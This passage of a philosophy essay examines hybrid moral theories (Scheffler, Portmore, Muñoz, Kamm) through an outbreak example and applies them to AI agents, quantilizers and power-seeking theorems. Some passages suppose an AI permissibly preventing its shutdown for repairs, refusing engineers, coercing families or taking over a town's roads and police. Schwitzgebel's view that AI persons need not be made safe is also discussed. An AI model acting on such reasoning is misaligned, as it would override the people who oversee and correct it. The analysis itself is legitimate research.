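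Baum also makes the broader argument that AI alignment, the attempt to make systems behave as they should, should be judged by more than morality. The law and the user's intentions are also standards, so a system that followed a perfect moral theory might still be badly aligned. This is true, but it does not show that the machine may do the shopping if morality requires it to leave. The argument from ownership is better because it explains why morality might allow the shopping.

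If the system is only a tool, it has no duties, and we should ask what the Joneses, who unlike the machine have interests of their own, may do with it. This approach works well when the system buys groceries, but less well when a health system decides by itself whether to lock people in. Baum suggests that people who knowingly deploy a system may be directly responsible for the principles it follows and indirectly responsible for what it does. But the town may never have considered what the system should do in an outbreak, and the town's own prerogatives would not forbid coercion if coercion were optimal.

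A borrowed prerogative can also permit harm. In another of Baum's examples, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table for his wedding anniversary, and Adam may have got it by threatening the shift manager. Suppose the table is worth 5 units to Peter and the threat makes other people worse off by 20. The pure-cost prerogative lets Peter make the threat if M is at least 4, so it also lets Adam make it for him. The no-harm prerogative forbids both of them to make it. Peter's approval would not change this, because he cannot delegate a permission he does not have.

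Delegation also does not forbid the optimal act. A machine acting for the Joneses is permitted to do their shopping, but it is also permitted to leave and build wells. The Joneses presumably wanted a machine that was required to do the shopping.

### Would it be better if the system had interests?

Hybrid theorists thus face a dilemma about AI agents. If an agent has no interests and is not acting on anyone else's prerogative, it must do whatever is best, however drastic. If it has interests, it is still allowed to do whatever is best, but also to favour itself.

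A duty to perform drastic optimal acts is sometimes welcome. Baum describes a household robot that sees a child about to be hit by a bus. It saves the child by pushing a bystander aside, at the risk of breaking his rib, and even the bystander applauds. Many people would think it wrong for a robot with nothing to lose to stand and watch. The duty is troubling because it also applies in the cases of the infected families, Sophie's savings and the rich uncle.

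Giving the system interests creates a different problem. Suppose engineers want to shut a system down for repairs. The shutdown would set back the system's plans by 10 units, but leaving it unrepaired would make its users 60 units worse off. At M = 10, the pure-cost prerogative permits the system to prevent the shutdown. The no-harm prerogative forbids this if preventing the shutdown counts as harming the users, but it might still permit the system to refuse to help the engineers.

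Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that we should not design AI persons to be safe, and should accept some risk that they will act against human interests. Schwitzgebel calls an AI system a person if its moral standing is similar to a human being's, and safe if people can rely on it not to act against those interests. His reason is that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put her own interests first, even when this harms others.

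We could try to build a system that had interests but never put them first. Schwitzgebel's example is Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve a girl named Josie. Schwitzgebel thinks creating her would be an atrocity, because she would be our equal but could not value herself as one. He acknowledges that classical utilitarians may disagree, since Klara is happy and makes other people happy. But her selflessness would not protect everyone else. If she were devoted to the general good instead of to Josie, she would lock the infected families in without hesitation.

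A system with interests could be somewhat safer for the families than one without, if it had a no-harm prerogative. It would not be permitted to coerce them for its own benefit, and it might be permitted to refuse to coerce them for the town's benefit. But it could refuse only if coercing them would set back its own interests enough. If persuasion were tedious for it and coercion were easy, it would have to lock them in whatever the value of M.

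Developers could try to prevent this by giving the system a strong aversion to coercion. Suppose that coercing people would then damage its interests, but persuading them or staying out would not. At M = 10, an aversion worth 5 units would permit it to stop at persuasion, because others would lose 50 units, 10 times as much. It still would not be permitted to stay out, because persuading the families would do more good without damaging its interests. This seems a better result than the doctor's, since she is permitted to stay at home but not to stop at persuasion.

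Yet the system would still be free to lock the families in. Coercion would become wrong only if the aversion were worth more than 50 units, because coercion's total would then fall below the 130 for persuasion. In that case, the families would be protected because of the system's distress. If the aversion were worth only 4 units, the system would have a duty to lock them in.

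## What decides which permitted act an agent performs?

Scheffler's rule would permit a system with a moderate aversion to coercion either to lock the infected families in or to stop at persuasion, but it does not settle which the system will do. A theory with moral options sorts the available acts into permitted and forbidden ones. When several are permitted, something else must determine which one the agent performs, which may be its motives, its character, or a selection rule that someone has built into it.

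### Motives as a brake

At M = 13, the doctor may stay out, persuade or coerce. M is the most weight she may give her own interests relative to other people's. Suppose the weight she actually gives them is w, and she chooses the act with the highest weighted total. Staying out is then worth 10w + 100, persuading 4w + 130, and coercing 180. She coerces the families by locking them in if w is below 8, and stays out if it is above 8. What happens to the families therefore depends on w, and M matters only if it rules out the act she prefers.

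Most people care about themselves and those close to them far more than about strangers, so they seldom do what is best overall when it would require a large personal sacrifice. Suppose 100 towns have the same outbreak and 95 of their doctors have a w above 8. The other five doctors will lock families in. If one impartial AI system ran all 100 health services, it would do so in every town, and a mistake about the disease would harm 100 towns instead of five.

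But this restraint depends on what the doctor would lose by acting. If the town compensated her fully for her lost friends and evenings, even a very selfish doctor would have no reason to stay at home.

Scruples are a better restraint. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that money would help with many of his goals, but that he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A doctor may feel the same way about imprisoning her neighbours. An agent whose only project is the general good has no such scruples, unless the ranking of outcomes includes them. It will perform the optimal act every time, and a hybrid theory gives it no reason not to.

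### When the best act earns praise

Moral praise can also push an agent towards the optimal act. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, describes a theory he calls Schefflerian utilitarianism. On this theory, an act is permissible unless some alternative has both more utility for other people and a higher total when the agent's own utility counts, say, ten times as much as anyone else's. He illustrates it with a donor who has four options.

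| Act | Donor | Others | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 10 | 17 | Merely permissible |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 6 | Impermissible |
| Third | 1 | 15 | 16 | Supererogatory |
| Fourth | −1 | 20 | 19 | Supererogatory |

The fourth act is optimal. The first could be giving $1,000 a month to charity and the fourth giving $3,000, which would leave the donor with just enough to live on. Act-consequentialism requires the larger gift, but Portmore's theory makes it optional and admirable, as most people would see it.

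The third act shows how this theory differs from Scheffler's. Compared with the first act, it leaves the donor 6 worse off and others only 5 better off. Scheffler's rule forbids it because the first act is better both in total and for the donor. Portmore's version permits it because people may usually give up their own good for someone else's smaller good, as when you give a friend your last two aspirins although your own headache is slightly worse.

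This extra freedom to make sacrifices extends the guarantee to the act that does most for others. That act is permitted whatever the alternatives, even if it is so bad for the agent that it is not optimal. Suppose the doctor could stand guard at the families' doors day and night, with a value of −20 for her and 185 for everyone else. The total is 165, less than the 180 for locking them in, so Scheffler's rule forbids standing guard. Portmore's theory permits both acts.

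Portmore requires a supererogatory act to be optional, commendable, and beyond the call of duty, which means doing more of something there is moral reason to do. The fourth gift meets all three conditions. Parents and teachers encourage children to admire such acts, and a developer might likewise train a system to do more than duty requires. But if an agent always chooses the morally best of its permitted acts, and outcomes determine which act is best, it will behave exactly as an act-consequentialist would, and the prerogative will affect only what we could blame it for.

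### Reasons that require and reasons that justify

As *Accommodating Options* explains it, Portmore's own theory ranks acts both morally and all things considered, and an act is permissible if no alternative is better in both rankings. Moral reasons count in both, but the agent's self-interest counts only in the second, so it can *justify* an act but cannot *require* one. The doctor's wish to keep her friends may make it permissible to stay at home, but it cannot make it her duty. The town's interest in stopping the disease is a moral reason, so it could justify an act or require one.

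On any theory of this form, the act at the top of the moral ranking is permitted, because no alternative can rank above it in both rankings. Scheffler's ranking condition guarantees the same thing. If the moral ranking depends only on outcomes, locking the families in comes first and is always permitted. If the ranking also includes a strong moral reason against imprisoning people, persuading may come first instead.

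*Accommodating Options* objects that self-interest is sometimes a moral reason. Suppose we find some manna that would give either me 100 units of happiness or you 10, and neither of us has any claim to it. I may take it or leave it for you. If my happiness has no moral weight for me, leaving it is morally better and taking it is selfish, though permitted. That seems wrong, since the manna would do ten times as much good if I took it. But if my happiness does have moral weight, taking the manna comes first in both rankings, so I am not allowed to leave it for you.

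The paper's own rule permits an act if every morally better alternative would require an unreasonably larger sacrifice from the agent, or if the act falls short of the reasonable alternatives only because of losses that the agent herself bears. I may therefore leave you the manna, since only I lose by doing so. The rule doesn't specify what makes one act morally better than another, so it can be combined with restrictions, but it still permits whatever is morally best.

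The number of gentle acts permitted also depends on how we measure the agent's sacrifice. Scheffler and Portmore compare each act with every alternative. One could instead compare each act only with doing nothing. At M = 10, neither persuading nor coercing does enough good, compared with staying out, to require the doctor's sacrifice. Both are then optional, and she may stop at persuasion. The drawback is that this approach also permits someone to lose both arms saving one child when she could have saved two for the same loss.

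### Whose sacrifice is it?

Daniel Muñoz also separates the ranking of acts from the permission to choose a lower-ranked one, but he bases the permission on rights. His dissertation, *What We Owe to Ourselves*, begins with a case in which a stranger needs your spare kidney more than you do. You may keep it, and nobody may take it from you. Muñoz thinks both are true because the kidney is yours.

He proposes that people have the same rights against themselves as against others. For example, your right that nobody remove your kidney without your consent is also a right against yourself. This right does not make donating wrong, because you consent by choosing to donate. But as long as you have not chosen to donate, you can appeal to the right when somebody demands the kidney. The right justifies keeping the kidney, but it does not make keeping it any better. On this view, we must do what is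 best unless we have a right not to.

A right against oneself may sound incoherent. In 1959, Marcus Singer argued that if I have a duty to myself, I must be able to release myself from it, but that nobody can release himself from an obligation. Muñoz replies that people do this all the time. For example, a student can end the obligation to sit an exam by signing a form to drop the class. Muñoz accepts that a duty we can cancel at will gives us no reason to comply, which may make it seem hardly a duty, but he needs it only to explain why we may refuse.

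Unlike a hybrid theory, the view distinguishes between the agent's own claims and other people's. Muñoz describes Amanda, who can save a stranger only by crushing her own arm. She may do so because it is her arm and she consents. She could also crush Clayton's arm if he agreed, but if he refused, her own willingness would not remove his right against it. Likewise, the doctor can waive her claim to her evenings and her friendships, but only the families can waive their claim not to be locked in.

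This also helps with an agent that has no interests. If a machine has no rights, then on Muñoz's view it also seems to have no prerogative, and must do what is best where nobody's rights are at stake. But the families have rights against it, just as they do against the doctor. It would have to build wells for the poor, and still could not imprison people just because doing so raised the total.

Muñoz leaves open whether we should accept all this. He thinks that a theorist who rejects rights against oneself must treat it as a coincidence that you may refuse to give up your kidney and that others may not take it. Scheffler can answer that it is no coincidence, because the permission to refuse belongs to morality, while the prohibition on taking, in his view, may have no good justification. That answer is consistent, but few people would welcome its implication that a surgeon might be permitted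 to take your kidney without your consent.

### Can harming someone else be supererogatory?

At M = 10, the doctor may stay at home, so locking the families in is optional. Locking them in also has the best outcome and does more for others than duty requires. If outcomes determine what there is most moral reason to do, locking them in meets all of Portmore's conditions for a supererogatory act.

The nephew who kills his uncle for charity is harder to admire. At M = 20, he would lose enough through remorse and the risk of prison that he has no duty to kill, so killing his uncle anyway seems supererogatory. A nephew who felt no remorse and lost nothing would only be doing his duty, and it is hard to believe that remorse could make the same killing heroic.

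A hybrid theorist could restrict praise to cases where the agent's own sacrifice produces the good. The uncle's money and life save the ten strangers, and the nephew's remorse helps nobody. The donor, by contrast, gives away his own income. This restriction gives a more sensible account of generosity. If Clayton agrees to lose his arm, he gets the main credit, not Amanda.

But changing what counts as generous does not change what is permitted. The nephew may still kill, and the outcome would still be better than if he refused, although we would no longer call him a hero. To make the killing wrong, we would have to say that the uncle has a claim that the sum of benefits does not override. Portmore offers a version of his theory that does this by multiplying the harm from breaching a restriction by 500, but that version is no longer a hybrid theory.

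The weaker change still affects which permitted act an agent performs. An agent that wants to be generous, in the restricted sense, will look for sacrifices of its own to make, while one that wants to do the most good may find that other people's sacrifices are more useful.

### Accepting what is good enough

An agent might avoid the optimal act by using a selection rule that doesn't require looking for it. One such rule is *satisficing*, which means accepting any outcome at or above some level. If the doctor accepts any total of at least 120, she rules out staying out (110) but can accept either persuading (134) or coercing (180). She no longer has to coerce, but the rule gives her no reason not to. If she chose at random between the two acceptable acts, there would be a 50% chance that she locked the families in.

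As a theory of what is permissible, satisficing has a worse problem, which Portmore takes from Ben Bradley. Suppose any outcome within 80 units of the best is good enough. You could spend the day on an important project, for a total of 190. Or you could abandon it, which makes you 10 worse off, and persuade seven people not to give money to Oxfam, which makes others 70 worse off. The total is 110, just within the limit, so you may do it. If you persuade only six, the total is 120, and on this theory your act is supererogatory, although it leaves everyone, including you, worse off than if you had done the project.

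The doctor could misuse the rule in the same way. Suppose she locked the families in and also burned their furniture, costing them another 55 units. The total would be 125, still above 120. Act-consequentialism would forbid the burning because it does no good.

*Accommodating Options* discusses a repair by Jason Rogers. On this repair, an act that reaches the required level is permitted only if it also leaves things no worse than they were and any appreciably better alternative would involve a significant extra loss for the agent. This forbids burning the furniture, since the doctor could lock the families in without burning it and lose nothing. It permits persuading, if the 4 units she saves count as significant.

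Rogers also includes a clause saying that maximizing is always permissible, which Scheffler's rule guarantees through its ranking condition. The clause is needed for cases in which no act reaches the required level, but in those cases it makes maximizing the only permitted act. If the level were 200, none of the doctor's three acts would be good enough, and she would have a duty to lock the families in, however much she had to sacrifice. *Accommodating Options* adds that nothing in the theory explains where the level should be. The theory permits neglect if the level is low, and removes the freedom that made satisficing attractive if it is high.

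### Sampling from trusted conduct

Another approach is to limit how far an agent may depart from what trusted people ordinarily do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a proposed safer alternative to a maximizer. If a maximizer's instructions omit something its operators care about, it may find a solution they never intended. For instance, a system told only to make money on the stock market might do so even if it caused a crash.

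A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as a record of how often competent people choose each act. It ranks the acts by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the acts those people sometimes perform.

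Suppose that in past outbreaks 60 per cent of doctors stayed out, 39.5 per cent persuaded and 0.5 per cent coerced. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the 0.5 per cent who coerced and 9.5 of the 39.5 per cent who persuaded. We multiply these shares by ten so that they add up to 100 per cent. The system therefore coerces 5 per cent of the time and persuades 95 per cent of the time, whereas a maximizer always coerces.

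The same step gives a general limit on harm. Write D(a) for the probability of act a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for any cost of the act that the ranking leaves out. An act in the top fraction has its probability divided by q. An act on the boundary is only partly included, so its probability rises by less, and the others drop to zero. Hence

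Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every act.

If costs are never negative, we can multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the acts:

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of a system that imitates the trusted doctors. Suppose imprisonment does the families a further 200 units of harm that the ranking omits. The imitator chooses imprisonment with probability 0.005, so the expected hidden harm is 0.005 × 200 = 1 unit. The quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.05, which gives 0.05 × 200 = 10 units. A maximizer would be certain to choose it and would cause all 200.

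The method's great advantage is that nobody needs to know what the hidden cost is to do this calculation. But the limit is only as good as the distribution. If 10 per cent of the doctors had coerced, the quantilizer would coerce every time. The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If a drastic plan takes three steps, each of which trusted people take 1 per cent of the time, quantilizing each step separately could raise the plan's chance from one in a million to one in a thousand.

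Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on how the ranking errs. It holds if the ranking overlooks harms, as long as the benefits it overlooks are limited. If hidden benefits could be unlimited, a huge hidden benefit in the low-scoring acts might cancel a huge hidden harm in the high-scoring ones, making the trusted distribution look harmless on average even though its top tenth was disastrous.

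Carey tested the method on three simple simulated tasks in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping figure for leaning forward, and the conventionally trained optimizer learned to fall over. Quantilizers did better than optimizers on all three tasks by the designer's standard. Compared with plain imitation, one quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. According to a comment in a Forethought newsletter, how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

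A quantilizer can also conflict with the moral theory it is supposed to serve. At M = 10, Scheffler's rule forbids the doctor to stop at persuasion, the act the quantilizer usually picks. If a system acting on her behalf first removed the forbidden acts, it could only stay out or coerce, and quantilizing over those two options would lead it to coerce about 8 per cent of the time. A system with no interests and no borrowed prerogative could only coerce, so quantilizing would not protect the families at all.

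### Do other decision rules also lead to power?

Replacing maximization with another decision rule may not make an agent safer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that many decision rules, including satisficing, share the tendency to seek power that an earlier theorem had established for optimal ones.

They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer stays alive in four of the six, choosing death only when it is worth 10. An agent that always chose the *worst* outcome would also stay alive in four. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 is certain to stay alive when death is worth 0, and otherwise has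 an even chance of staying alive.

The theorem assumes that the decision rule is *retargetable*, meaning that whenever its settings make it favour the smaller set of outcomes, here death, several different rearrangements of those settings would make it favour the larger set. With n such rearrangements, at least n times as many settings make it favour the larger set as the smaller one. An agent that always ran into the ghost, whatever its settings, would not be retargetable. Staying alive keeps more outcomes within reach, and Turner and Tadepalli treat keeping options open as a form of power.

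The theorem covers quantilizers only when the trusted distribution is uniform, giving every outcome the same starting probability. Taylor's proposal relies on a distribution that is far from uniform because people already avoid most drastic acts. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results do not prove that anyone will build a system that seeks power over the world. For example, the results do not apply to a rule that cannot be retargeted, and they give no reason to worry about a system whose goals match people's.

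Later work has disputed how much such theorems predict. Thorstad focuses on the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, but his main objection also applies to the 2022 result, since both count rearrangements of an agent's values. An agent that values being shut down above everything else will let people shut it down, even though most rearrangements of its values would have led it to resist. To apply these theorems to real systems, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each set of values.

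Thorstad adds that if keeping options open were what mattered, we could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the system only counted sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter the network because it offered so many options, and the danger would be easy to remove. A sophisticated agent might instead see that all those states amount to the same thing, but then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

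Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that they will. Tarsney considers agents that maximize expected utility and measures their power by the range of probabilities they can give to different outcomes. Some kinds of power are useful for most possible goals. But situations can't be completely ranked by power in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

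Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25 per cent and leaves the rest equally likely. An agent that is content with all the outcomes but one will prefer the first option, while an agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of that outcome instead of one in nine. So neither option gives more power for every purpose. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any maximizer would benefit from being able to bring about almost any outcome.

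If an agent is devoted to the general good, we can ask directly whether more power would help it, without guessing at its goals or counting rearrangements. Suppose the health system could take control of the town's roads and police, which would help it stop this outbreak and later ones. If the benefit to everyone else were 250 after subtracting the loss of self-government, taking control would be better than locking the families in, which is worth 180. A hybrid theory would permit the takeover, and a system with nothing to lose would have a duty to carry it out unless it had a still better option. If the loss of self-government were 100 units greater, the takeover would be forbidden, and the theorems make no difference to either verdict.

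### A filter and a chooser

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a proposal that separates which acts are permitted from how an AI chooses among them. Bostrom first considers building an AI that would do whatever is morally right. One worry is that morality might demand too much. If pleasure were the only good, for instance, the best act might be to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, leaving nothing for human beings.

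His alternative is that the AI should choose a morally permissible act that humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* would favour. This is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

A prerogative suits Bostrom's purpose because it lets suboptimal acts through the filter, but the AI must be able to use it. If the health system has no interests and may not borrow anyone else's prerogative, Scheffler's rule permits only the optimal act. Humanity's idealized wishes would then matter only when acts tied for best, and the proposal would be equivalent to the one it was meant to replace.

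Suppose instead that the system may give the infected families' interests ten times the usual weight. Persuading and coercing then both pass the filter, and the idealized wishes decide between them. Those wishes might favour persuading, if people who knew more and thought more clearly still hated the idea of being locked in their homes for other people's benefit. But reflection might also make people more impartial, and then their wishes would favour coercing, which produces the larger total. The families' safety would depend entirely on which of these is true, because the extra weight permits persuading but doesn't forbid coercing. Only a filter that sometimes removed the optimal act could rule out coercing before the idealized wishes are consulted.

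## What does a moral restriction forbid, and can it be justified?

A restriction removes the optimal act from the permitted set, which no prerogative can do. Suppose the doctor follows Scheffler's rule but also accepts a ban on locking people in. She sets aside the acts the ban forbids, then applies the rule to the rest. With coercing ruled out, persuading has the better outcome of the two remaining acts, so the rule permits it at every M. She now compares staying out only with persuading, and the rule permits staying out if M is at least 5.

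| Value of M | Permitted without the ban | Permitted with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Coerce | Persuade |
| 5 to just under 8 | Coerce | Stay out or persuade |
| 8 to just under 12.5 | Stay out or coerce | Stay out or persuade |
| 12.5 or more | Any of the three | Stay out or persuade |

The ban protects the families no matter what the doctor has to lose. It also permits her to stop at persuasion when M = 10, which was wrong only in comparison with coercing, an option the ban rules out. The health system, which saves nothing by staying out, would have to persuade the families rather than lock them in.

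This protection reduces the total from 180 to 134, the amount that persuading produces, and most of the loss falls on townspeople who catch the disease. A defender of the ban must be able to explain to them why the doctor may not do what would help them most.

### Absolute restrictions and thresholds

An absolute ban would forbid the doctor from locking in one family even to save a country. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would torture one child to death if this would make everyone else happy. Scheffler points out that someone can refuse without being an absolutist, because an absolutist would also have to refuse if torturing the child were the only way to stop everyone else in the world from being tortured to death.

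Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, defends a view less extreme than absolutism. Leona, a surgeon, could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Janik can stop nuclear bombs from killing everyone between Washington and Boston, but only by killing an innocent bystander, because the detonator is inside the bystander's body. An absolutist forbids both killings, while a moderate permits only Janik's, because the number of lives at stake in his case is above the threshold at which killing becomes permissible.

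In the outbreak, if the doctor locks the families in rather than persuading them, the families lose 40 and the rest of the town gains 90, a ratio of 2.25. Suppose the ban applies unless the gain is at least five times the victims' loss. The gain would then have to reach 200, so the doctor may not coerce the families. If the gain were ten times larger, at 900, the ratio would be 22.5 and the ban would no longer apply.

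Passing the threshold may require her to coerce, not just permit her to. The ban no longer rules coercion out, and coercing now does so much good that her prerogative may not excuse her from it. If the gain is exactly 200, coercing would leave everyone else with 290. Staying out would leave them 190 worse off to save her 10, which requires an M of 19, and stopping at persuasion requires an M of 40. So at M = 10, coercing is wrong if the gain is 199 and her duty if it is 200. A moderate could avoid this jump by letting people refuse to do such harm even above the threshold, but neither the ban nor Scheffler's prerogative includes that extra permission.

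In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) says Larry Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary, and that their only purpose is to save restrictions from counterexamples. Nothing about the outbreak explains why the number should be 5 rather than 3 or 50. A hybrid theorist can hardly object to this, since nobody knows what M is either. The charge that thresholds are ad hoc is more serious. If the families have a claim not to be locked in, a moderate should be able to explain why a large benefit to other people defeats that claim when a smaller benefit does not.

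Restrictions with thresholds also constrain people least when the stakes are highest. They permit harm only when the benefit is enormous, and people usually consider drastic acts because they expect an enormous benefit. Someone who believes that his country will perish unless he seizes power will think the benefit is far above any threshold.

He may well be wrong, because the benefits of a drastic act are often harder to estimate than the harm. The doctor can see what imprisonment does to a family, but she has to guess how many infections it prevents. If the true gain is 90 and she thinks it is 270, she will lock the families in, believing the ban no longer applies. Small chances of huge benefits create a similar problem. A one per cent chance of a gain of 100,000 has an expected value of 1,000, which is 25 times what the families would lose.

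Some ways of measuring the gain make a threshold harder to pass. In an interview published as Voorhoeve's *Frances Kamm* (2009), Kamm describes Judith Thomson's view that we should compare the victim's loss with what each of the other people stands to lose, one at a time. Suppose that locking in four infected families would make each family lose 10 and would benefit 9,000 other people by 0.1 each. The total gain is 900, but nobody who gains has nearly as much at stake as any of the families, so on Thomson's view the gain would not justify locking them in. This rules out drastic acts that bring small benefits to a great many people, but not those that would save people from losses as bad as the victims' own, or worse.

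Alexander also objects that moderates treat people as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. Johnson replies that the restriction still applies to Janik, although he may infringe it. Suppose Janik has to kill one person to save 10,001, while Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 by giving away a million dollars. The net number of lives saved is the same, but Claudia can be proud of what she did, while Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse and may owe reparation. That seems to be how a decent person would react, and compensation would matter to the families if the doctor locked them in. But Janik's remorse does not protect the bystander he kills.

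### Why forbid one violation that would prevent five?

Scheffler takes seriously what he calls the asymmetry thesis, that we can find a principled reason for a prerogative but no comparable reason for restrictions. This is stronger than his claim that accepting a prerogative does not commit anyone to restrictions, because even if that claim is true, restrictions might have a justification of their own.

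The difficulty is clearest in cases like his example of the six agents. Suppose that five frightened neighbours will each lock up a different family unless the doctor locks up a sixth. Each imprisonment would do the family 10 units of harm and would not help stop the disease. The no-harm prerogative would permit her to lock up the sixth family, but an agent-centred restriction would forbid it. If imprisoning people is so objectionable, it seems odd that she must let it happen five times rather than do it once.

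The terribleness of imprisonment doesn't justify the restriction, because five imprisonments are at least as terrible as one. Scheffler thinks the same answer applies if the terrible thing is that somebody is used as a means, or that one person wrongs another. As with Nozick's appeal to the separateness of persons, whatever is true of the sixth family is also true of the other five.

A defender of the restriction might reply that the doctor is more responsible for what she does than for what she fails to prevent. Scheffler objects that this belief and the restriction are "two sides of the same coin", so someone who doubts one will doubt the other. He wants a reason for the restriction that does not already assume it, just as his reason for the prerogative does not assume the prerogative.

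In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), Scheffler traces the apparent paradox to what he calls maximizing rationality. If you accept that a goal is desirable and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then, other things equal, it is rational to choose that option. People reason this way in every part of life, whether or not they are consequentialists. This explains why restrictions can seem puzzling even to those who firmly believe in them.

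One possible reply is that morality gives each person only the goal of committing no violations herself, not the goal of reducing the total number. Egoism has this structure. It tells each person to pursue her own advantage even if this means that fewer people overall can maximize theirs, and nobody finds that paradoxical. But Scheffler doubts that a defender of restrictions can give the same reply. The defender holds that the doctor may not lock people up even when it would suit her, and it would be hard to see why she should hold back if it didn't matter morally whether people were locked up.

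Kamm gives another reason to think that the number of violations matters. In the interview, Voorhoeve suggests that valuing rights may be like valuing friendship, since nobody shows that he cares about friendship by dropping one friend to make two new ones. Kamm disagrees, because if we can protect either one person or five others from having their rights violated, without mistreating anyone, we should protect the five. A defender of restrictions therefore has to explain why we should go by the larger number there but not when the doctor could prevent five imprisonments by imprisoning one person.

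### Foot on better and worse outcomes

The philosopher Philippa Foot thought the paradox came from careless use of the phrase "a better state of affairs". According to Voorhoeve, she returns such phrases to their everyday use, in which they describe what a benevolent person should want. Benevolence aims at the good of others, so a benevolent person riding out to a rescue will want to save the larger number. But justice is also a virtue, and it limits what people may do out of benevolence. Foot argued that when justice forbids an act, we can no longer ask whether the act and its results would make a better state of affairs. If she is right, the doctor who refuses to lock up a family is not choosing the worse outcome, because the comparison has no clear sense.

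Scheffler gives three reasons to doubt this. First, we do seem to understand the comparison. People often describe a moral dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results on the whole, and they need not be consequentialists to do so. Second, we can state the paradox without mentioning states of affairs, by saying that fewer families will be locked up if the doctor acts and that it would be morally preferable if none were. Third, Foot admitted that consequentialism haunts even people who reject it, which is hard to explain if its central question means nothing to them.

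The second reason seems decisive. Foot could avoid it only by denying that it is morally preferable that nobody be locked up. To see what that would involve, Scheffler considers the view that virtues are traits that help the people who have them to live well. On that view, the doctor should refrain from injustice for the sake of her own life, just as an egoist would, and the paradox disappears. Scheffler isn't sure that Foot would accept this, and he thinks it plainly fails to capture what is ordinarily wrong with injustice, since the main objection to imprisoning a family is not that it is bad for the doctor's character.

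Restrictions may still be defensible. Scheffler allows that someone might show that they fit maximizing rationality after all, or that they belong to another kind of rationality that we also have reason to respect. But he does not think it is enough to point out that restrictions feel natural, because maximizing feels natural too. Until someone explains how the two fit together, he says, it will seem that "human practical reason may be at war with itself".

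### The victim's status

Kagan, whom Mack (1998) quotes in *Deontic Restrictions Are Not Agent-Relative Restrictions*, argues that an act compromises someone's moral integrity only if it is wrong. So we can't explain why it would be wrong for the doctor to lock the family up by saying that she should refuse in order to preserve her integrity.

Kamm has a case that supports the same conclusion. Suppose a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and the only way he can now stop it is to kill a sixth person. If he cared about his record, he should prefer to kill one person rather than five. Yet Kamm tells Voorhoeve that the man may not kill the sixth person, and most people would presumably agree. She concludes that the reason for the restriction has to do with the potential victims.

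Mack had already proposed a victim-focused account in *Moral Individualism* (1989). He holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, not merely because their results are bad. If that is correct, a restriction on imprisonment is not based on how bad imprisonments are, so it does not require the doctor to minimize their number. The account also makes it easier to see why she may not lock people up when it suits her, because each family has a claim against her.

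This account has a sensible implication for Williams's story about Jim, who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. Mack notes that all twenty captives are begging Jim to accept the captain's offer. Since they have authorized the killing, the restriction no longer applies, and it would be self-indulgent for Jim to refuse. A victim-focused restriction can thus permit an extremely drastic act if the people it would harm agree to it, as the infected families have not.

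Kamm explains the restriction by what its absence would imply about everyone's moral status. A review of her 2006 book *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. Suppose morality permitted someone to violate Joe's rights to prevent similar violations of Jim's and Susan's. All three would then have a lower status, since it would be permissible to use any of them in this way. If morality forbids it, Jim and Susan are wronged, but all three remain people whom nobody may treat this way, which Kamm calls being highly *inviolable*.

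Kamm's claim avoids Scheffler's argument about numbers. Scheffler pointed out that all the potential victims have the same features, so protecting one of them cannot matter more than protecting five. Kamm's claim is about what it is permissible to do to a person, not how many people are mistreated, and what is permissible does not change if the neighbours act wrongly.

But inviolability is not the only sign of status. Kagan objects that the less we may do to one person to save others, the less we may do to save anyone, so people who become more inviolable also become less "saveable". Why should the families' status depend on whether the doctor may lock them in, rather than on how much she may do to save them from others who would? Kamm answers that saveability reflects a person's status only when we consider what we should do to save her as an individual. Someone might sacrifice a valuable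 jug to save many knick-knacks without thinking that any single knick-knack is valuable. Voorhoeve replies that the number of knick-knacks needed to justify the sacrifice is still some evidence of what each is worth, which seems right.

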